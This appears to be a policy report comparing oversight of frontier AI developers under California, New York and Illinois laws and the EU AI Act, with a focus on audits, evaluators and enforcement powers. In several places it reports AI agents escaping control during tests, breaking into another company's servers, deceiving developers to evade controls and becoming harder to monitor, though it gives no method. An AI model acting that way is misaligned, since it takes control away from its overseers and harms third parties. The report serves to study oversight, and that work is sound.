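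The July attack also exposed a gap in the incident rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, it counts only in narrower circumstances, such as when the model deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increased the catastrophic risk. An incident in which agents break into another company's servers may therefore not count. One of the proposals Newsom put to experts in September was to add loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the definition, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

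The state's lawsuit against OpenAI also suggests that SB 53 may not cover the attack. In its first big case over an escaped AI system, California brought two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, that it could have brought against any other business. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 would have allowed up to $1 million. This doesn't prove that SB 53 doesn't cover the attack, since the older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits.

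SB 53 applies to the hypothetical case in which the team lead gave staff a model that had not had its cyber test. The company broke its own framework, which the law requires it to follow. Officials would learn of this only if the company mentioned it in a summary or someone inside reported it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act went through the same change in less time. Its first version, from March 2025, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting 90 days after they first qualified as large. The version that both houses passed that June had no audit requirement, but it forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the audit requirement was gone, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that a company could face enormous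 fines for minor technical violations, which suggests that the audit was not the only part developers disliked.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with language much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Summaries of the New York law conflict because some describe the old text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York covers only models with computing costs above $100 million and only risks to at least 100 people. Both figures match the June 2025 version of the act, before it was amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the amended act as S.8828 and describes the definitions and thresholds in California, New York and Illinois as closely aligned.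 Latham & Watkins gives New York the same thresholds as California, which are 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue, and a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's main addition is an office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office can issue regulations and must report on its work every year. The levy and the disclosure statements described earlier start on 1 January 2027. Large developers must renew the statements every two years and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

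Of the three states, New York has the best institutional setting for supervision because its Department of Financial Services already examines banks and insurers. But the department's power to examine banks comes from the Banking Law, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. The department's new office starts with documents that developers write about themselves. Its rule-making power may let it ask for more. How far it can go without a new statute is likely to be one of the first things developers dispute.

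### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of SB 53 and adds an audit requirement in section 10.

Under the act, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to follow a published framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little past conduct to judge. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

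The statute requires the audit to cover compliance only with section 10, though law firms often describe it as covering the whole act. Section 10 contains most of the requirements relevant here: the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal-use risks (normally every three months), and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor therefore has no statutory duty to check whether the company reported an escape to the state on time, though the company's framework must say how it identifies and responds to such incidents.

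The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied", list and explain any material deviations, and make recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge and have enough authority. The audit reviews risk governance, and the framework it covers must address the company's internal use of its models.

The invented company's skipped test would fall within the audit, but the auditor might reasonably decide that one missed test in 40 launches was not a material deviation and leave it off the list. The assessment of internal controls is more promising because it gives the auditor a reason to ask why a team lead could waive the test without anyone else's approval.

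**Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it every year. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear that a business like Accenture's, built partly on Anthropic's models, would count.

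The act requires an auditor to have shown that it can do the work, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in a few specialists could meet that test. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing. No equivalent standards exist for frontier AI, and the act does not direct any agency to write them.

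The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make the audit hard for anyone else to check, because a second reviewer needs a record of the evidence.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, for permitted reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must explain each redaction as far as it safely can.

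Under the Illinois act, officials can ask for access to the report, but the version they see may also be redacted. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full text. The Illinois act also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so its drafters expected that officials might sometimes hold one, perhaps obtained through a lawsuit or an investigation.

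The act does not require anyone in government to read the audit report or publish a summary of it, although officials must review incident reports and, from 2029, the emergency management agency must publish a yearly summary of them. The Attorney General can sue over a breach that an auditor describes. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no state body licenses auditors, inspects their work or can penalise them for a careless report.

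Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whether they break the framework or fail to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their second level of audit costs about $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped a thorough audit in the first year might pay no more than one that bought it. Bad publicity and the higher fine the next year would make skipping the audit a poor plan, but the fine alone gives a company little reason to choose a thorough audit over a light one.

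The employee protections in Illinois's SB 315 largely follow California's SB 53. Under both laws, large developers must let staff report problems anonymously and send them monthly updates on the investigation. The Illinois act's whistleblower section protects only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, which might exclude an engineer who objects to a launch. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting violations in good faith.

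### Why the audit passed in Illinois

Much of the wording of Illinois's audit clause, including the assessment of senior staff and the lead auditor's signature, comes from SB 1047, and the 90-day grace period was in New York's first draft. Illinois legislators did not solve the clause's design problems, and the politics had changed more than the text.

LegiScan records that the Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. The Republican leaders of both chambers were among the sponsors. The bill had been sitting in the Senate since January 2025, but it moved quickly after senators filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May. The Hugging Face attack could not have influenced the votes, because it happened days after Pritzker signed the act.

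Part of the explanation is probably that California and New York had already passed the contentious requirements. By the spring of 2026, large developers already had to write frameworks and publish reports, so the Illinois bill added only an audit. Audits had also come up early in the Illinois debate. Representative Daniel Didech, who became the bill's main House sponsor, had included third-party audits in an earlier proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

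Illinois also had less to lose than California. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California governor, unlike an Illinois governor, has to weigh a threat by either company to leave. This is an inference from the companies' locations, and no legislator's vote proves it.

The developers' position had also changed. In 2024 OpenAI argued that states should not regulate frontier safety at all. Its more recent proposal for a federal law includes yearly audits, so it no longer objects to required audits in principle. A letter about SB 315 itself would be stronger evidence, and a company may accept an audit more readily when it chooses the auditor, controls the redactions and has until 2028 to prepare. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law of this kind, which makes the Republican votes more striking.

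A developer can also comply with the Illinois act by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that regime requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the act's. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no legal requirements.

### California registers auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

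AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

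According to Mondaq, a registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and a later check of the audit would need those records. The auditor can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the audited matter at the company in the past 12 months. Its report must say whether the company followed its own safety standards, which comes close to covering whether it skipped a test. But the report goes to the company, and nothing requires the company to publish it.

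An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an evaluator can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. The 12-month ban was one of the more valuable protections in the bill because developers pay so much more than auditors' employers.

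Cost may have delayed the registry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated its cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. Two policy committees had backed the bill by 11 to 1 and 11 to 2, but FastDemocracy records that the Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August 2025, which stopped it for that year. The bill became law 12 months later.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier. The Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations if they show that they can assess AI risks and choose sound methods. A designated organization may accept payment at market rates from the company it checks, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, poor documentation or misleading reports. It must also convene working groups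 on standards, whose members will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The bill's history shows what its supporters gave up. It began as a measure about occupational therapists' records, and a later author replaced the whole text. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the successive versions:

| Version | What a certificate would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Early AI version | Give the developer a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage |
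| Next version | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise |
| Law as enacted | Count as evidence: an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The shield against lawsuits was the main reason a developer would have paid for a certificate, so fewer developers may seek one without it. An audit might still count as a mitigating factor in court, according to Mondaq. The shield would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a developer facing a lawsuit. Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, was the bill's official source, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom got its verifiers, but without the shield that would have created demand for them.

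Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California does not require audits, but it will register auditors and ban unregistered ones. A developer in San Francisco will need an Illinois audit a year before that ban begins. It is unclear whether the ban will then apply to Illinois audits, because it covers audits of the controls needed to comply with state law, which presumably means California law. The two states require nearly the same controls, so a cautious auditor will register anyway.

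Virginia may add a third approach. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a 2026 law, HB 797, directed a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors. The coalition, an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois and California bills, expects a bill in early 2027.

This is how the five questions come out for each law:

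| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | The developer | No outside checker required | The state staffs an office; no auditor required | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers, for the officials who read reports | Large developers, through a levy | The developer | The developer |
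| What may the checker see? | Unredacted material needed for the audit | What the developer must publish or report | What the developer must file, publish or report | Whatever is reasonably necessary, perhaps only on site and without notes | Whatever the contract allows |
| What may the checker order? | Nothing; the Attorney General could sue | Nothing; the Attorney General can sue | No halt to a model; the state can seek fines | Nothing; the Attorney General can sue | Nothing |
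| To whom does the checker answer? | The developer; the Attorney General could read the full report | The governor and legislature | The department, and through it the governor | The developer; the state and public get a redacted report | The developer; the state can strike it off |

### The executive order and the experts' report

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order doesn't bring forward the 2029 ban on unregistered auditors, which is in the statute.

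It also asked experts whether developers should have to host verification organizations in their laboratories, have outsiders verify their safety filings, and build a shutdown mechanism that an outsider tests. The last idea goes back to SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

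The four experts were Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who co-developed the idea of regulatory markets. Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state itself would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

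CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees. California would license auditors and could revoke their licences if they lack independence or skill. Under the proposals, the state should also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

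Assigning auditors to developers, which the experts only asked the state to consider, would be the biggest change. No state law passed so far takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, and Hadfield's earlier proposal also let developers choose.

They also suggest funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. If developers still negotiate those fees, this could discourage thorough audits, because the surcharge would add more to the price of a long audit than a short one. It would do less harm if the state set both the scope and the price of audits. The recommendations need legislation, which members can introduce once the new session opens on 7 December. A new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign it.

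## How the European Union supervises general-purpose AI models

California's experts want officials to be able to shut down a dangerous AI system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a similar power. Under the AI Act, a 2024 law, the Commission alone enforces the rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

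### What developers have to do

The strictest of these rules cover models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act puts any model trained with more than 10^25 operations in this category by default, whatever the developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

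Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of developing, selling or using it. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

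Developers do most of this themselves and report it to the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as claims about computing power and test results.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

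Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the AI Act, however, requires tests without specifying who must run them, and the preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The explicit requirement for outside testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

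A company that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test each model with systemic risk. There are two exceptions. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already been through the process, which the company must support with evidence such as benchmark scores. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

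The company must send the AI Office the evaluators' reports, or explain why it has none. After release, it must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. But the company still chooses the evaluators. The "similarly safe" exception rests on the same reasoning the team lead used to skip the cyber test in the invented case, although the Code requires evidence for it.

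OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The wording of Article 55 gives some support to Meta's argument about outside evaluators.

According to guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the Office will mainly check whether companies that signed the Code follow it. Other companies have to show in some other way that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

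### From a first question to a fine

The AI Office can open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), can also prompt it to act. The panel can vote by simple majority to issue a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model the Commission has not yet classified belongs in the systemic-risk group. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Office can respond to an alert with requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures, among other steps, but it does not have to.

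| Step | What the Commission needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | The developer's cooperation | None |
| Request for documents and information | A stated legal basis and purpose | The request sets a deadline |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate; the Office must first consult a board of member states | The decision sets a deadline for access |
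| Interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market | An urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | None fixed |
| Request for corrective measures | A need for them; for safety measures, an evaluation that raised serious concern | None fixed |
| Proceedings and preliminary findings | Suspected conduct that the Act punishes | The developer has at least 21 days to answer |
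| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | Normally five years from the breach; at most ten, plus any time in court |

The Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It doesn't have to complete every step in order. For example, it can demand access to a model before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission does not need a judge's approval at any step. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can read nearly all of its evidence, but the developer's employees see only a version with other companies' secrets removed.

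Corrective measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company can also be fined for refusing to answer a request or grant access.

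### What an evaluation could involve

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and its access can match that of the developer's employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it can't see what the evaluators are testing. By contrast, OpenAI's embedded assessors depend on what the company agrees to show them.

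AI Office staff can evaluate a model themselves, or the Commission can appoint outside experts, from the scientific panel or after a public call. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could make METR or Apollo Research awkward choices, since both have recently worked with OpenAI. The developer can object to an expert's qualifications or independence but can't choose a replacement. Having the Commission choose the evaluator removes much of the incentive to please the client that distorted Gujarat's pollution audits.

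Before it got these rights, the Commission had depended for months on developers to give it access voluntarily. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that from August the Commission would "ensure" it received access to Mythos if needed. The Commission has not announced a formal decision to demand access.

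Evaluations cover models, so they are a poor way to find out whether managers follow their own rules. Requests for information work better, because the Office can ask for any documents it needs to check compliance. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. But the Act's original section on general-purpose models doesn't mention interviews or give officials a right to enter a developer's offices.

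### The first four months

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data, and had not joined the informal dialogues, were asked about the summaries and about copyright. The widely reported figure of 30 companies therefore mostly concerns copyright and is little guide to how many developers were asked about safety.

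Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' summer break-ins before the public learned of them. But in November Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers don't always know what their agents are doing. Both accounts may be true, since she was talking about more incidents than the two that made headlines in July.

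Both companies also gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. According to Virkkunen, the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions on 6 November, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the request in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

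Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, findings of a breach or fines. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, but the Commission has not announced an alert from the panel.

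Four months is a short time for an investigation like this. The Office is still preparing secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also invited bids for outside technical help, including with evaluating the safety of AI agents. Until these are ready, it will have difficulty checking the companies' written answers by testing their models.

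### Does the Act cover a model nobody has released?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who read this exemption broadly argue that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that reading because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

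One way to reconcile the two provisions is to ask whether the developer already sells the model. If it does, testing the model is no longer research "prior to" its release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and count a model's life from its first large training run, so the duties also cover the earlier development of a model that the company later sells. The main model in the Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for the Commission because it was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

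In the hypothetical example of a coding model that staff used for a month without its cyber test, the Commission could more easily act against the company if it had made the model by further training one already on sale in the EU. The guidelines would then count the two as one model, and Article 55 would apply throughout. If the company had trained the model from scratch, it could argue that it had no obligations until release. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a developer facing a large fine has good reason to challenge them in court.

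### Compared with bank supervision

The EU also supervises banks. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, more than 100 in all. Each has a dedicated team of central bank and national supervisory staff that reviews it every year. Separate teams inspect the banks on site, and the banks pay for this supervision through a levy.

The AI Office has strong legal powers but few arrangements for routine supervision. The Act doesn't provide for yearly examinations, a team for each developer or inspectors based at the company, and developers of general-purpose models pay no levy. Agence Europe reported earlier this year that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office can demand deeper access to a model than any outside evaluator has negotiated, but it needs a reason to do so. In this respect it resembles the British regulator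 that orders a review of a firm it already has doubts about. A developer that raises no concerns may hear from the Office only in writing.

The Office would therefore be unlikely to find the invented company's missing test on its own. The Code requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether they followed their own frameworks and to record any lapses, but the company does that assessment itself. The engineer who objected could use the Office's new whistleblower tool, though EU law may do little to protect someone who works in California.

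The Office could act more like a bank supervisor without a new law. It could use its requests for information to compare the models each developer's staff use and those models' test results, as suggested earlier. Developers would probably cite the research exemption for models they have not released.

### Why some AI products go to private certifiers

The same Act makes companies pay outside checkers to certify some high-risk products. A company that puts AI into certain medical devices or machines, for example, needs a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private testing firm that a national authority has approved. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits also need a certificate, but a public authority does the check if the police or immigration authorities will use the system. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications,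 the company does its own assessment. Legislators have postponed these rules until December 2027 and August 2028.

The split is partly historical. The Commission's original 2021 proposal extended the EU's product-safety laws, which had relied on notified bodies for decades, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission supervises these models to make the best use of expertise at EU level, and the Act limits the role of existing certifiers at first because their experience is mainly in product safety.

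The practical case for the split is reasonable. A certifier can test a medical device, which has a defined purpose, against detailed standards, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose and few agreed standards. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so 27 national systems of certifiers would also have duplicated scarce skills.

Notified bodies have also failed badly at familiar work. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the notified body it paid, approved its quality system. The fraud came to light in 2010. TÜV said PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

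Developers of general-purpose models who follow the Code also choose their own outside evaluators. But these evaluators issue no certificate, and the Commission can still run its own tests on the model or take it off the market even after a favourable report.

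## How each design survives changes of government

The European Commission's powers over AI models come from a law that only the EU's legislators can change. In the United States, oversight of AI has mostly depended on who is president. People who want oversight to last therefore look for a design that needs little from the White House, most obviously a mandated private audit.

### Why private audits might last longer

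A new government that dislikes a public supervisor can cut its budget and replace its leaders. Mandated audits don't depend on government funding or appointees, because the law requires companies to hire and pay the auditors. The mandate also creates audit firms that rely on it for income and will lobby against its repeal.

Leicht expects outside evaluators' expertise to survive the contest between agencies over AI policy. But he accepts that someone in government must oversee the evaluators, and that overseer would again need a budget and appointees.

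Sexton thinks licensed private verifiers could also protect safety decisions from White House politics. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Private verifiers would only partly solve this problem, because under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to stop a model.

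### What a president can undo alone

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Officials had not yet finished the rule that would have made the reporting routine.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up soon after Biden's order, survived in a different form. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national-security risks, help American companies compete and resist burdensome foreign rules. The new name exaggerates the change, because CAISI went on testing models under voluntary agreements and its mission still includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. But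 no statute protects CAISI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a House draft in June 2026 proposed writing existing federal programmes into law, but Congress has not passed it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board did not survive the change of president. Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to investigate serious hacks, and in 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft's security failures. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Several members came from private companies, but that did not protect the board. Evaluators whose access to AI developers depended on a White House request would be just as easy to dismiss.

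### What a president can do to a body that Congress created

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and tried to shield it from politics. The president could remove its director only for cause, and the Federal Reserve funded it, so it didn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removing the director in 2020.

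The second protection failed in a way its designers had not planned for. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told staff to stop nearly all work, including examinations. He also told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. In April managers tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees, but the courts delayed the plan. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings it could lawfully use to pay the bureau. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and the bureau requested money again in January 2026.

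The bureau still exists because only Congress can abolish it, but it can't supervise anyone while its examiners have orders not to conduct examinations. An AI supervisor funded by its own levy could also stop supervising if its director decided not to spend the money.

Trump has also dismissed dozens of members of independent commissions whom the law let him remove only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued. In June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, and that the FTC exercises this power when it issues binding rules, itself decides cases against companies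 or sues in federal court.

The dissenting justices listed other agencies whose protections are now in doubt, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the SEC, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled in favour of a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection, while the National Law Review considers the constitutional question unsettled. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. The narrow reading seems safer. Either way, the exception draws on the history of central banking, so it would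 be hard to extend to an AI agency.

A federal supervisor that could fine a developer or halt a training run would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could replace its leaders at any time. Roberts left more room for bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature." An AI board that investigated accidents and published reports might therefore keep some protection from removal. That is uncertain, because the dissenters' list includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and can't fine anyone. Congress can probably still give an AI supervisor strong powers or, perhaps, strong protection from removal, but not both.

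Congress could instead require a minimum number of members, or a vote of more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may slow an agency or stop it from acting. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, lacked the members it needed to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump removed one of them. A supervisor in that position could not order a dangerous model offline. *Slaughter* concerns only the president's power, and each state has its own rules on who can dismiss the officials of its agencies.

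### Why some public bodies last

The OCC has survived many changes of president since it opened in 1863, as has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975. Protection from dismissal does not explain this well. The president has always been able to remove the Comptroller, who heads the OCC, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

A better explanation is that the companies need the agencies' licences and charters. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence or a national bank without a charter, and approval from a respected agency reassures insurers, lenders and neighbours. Banks and utilities often want a milder regulator, but few want no regulator at all. In recent years they have often got a milder one, since both agencies have lost staff and the OCC has told its examiners to focus less on process. An AI supervisor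 that issued licences might gain similar support from developers, and would face the same pressure to be lenient.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis and does not issue licences. A Conservative government set it up in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. Ministers of both parties have found its expertise useful, and developers can easily tolerate it because it can't order them to do anything. It has not yet faced a government that thought its work was a mistake.

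### Exemptions from private mandates

The yearly audit of listed companies is the best evidence that mandates for private audits last. American law has required it since the 1930s, and no government has come close to ending it, even after Enron. But newer mandates, which companies and investors have had less time to come to rely on, have fared worse.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of listed companies to assess internal controls as well as accounts. The requirement took effect for large companies in 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for small ones, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently over the objections of the accounting firms' trade group. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

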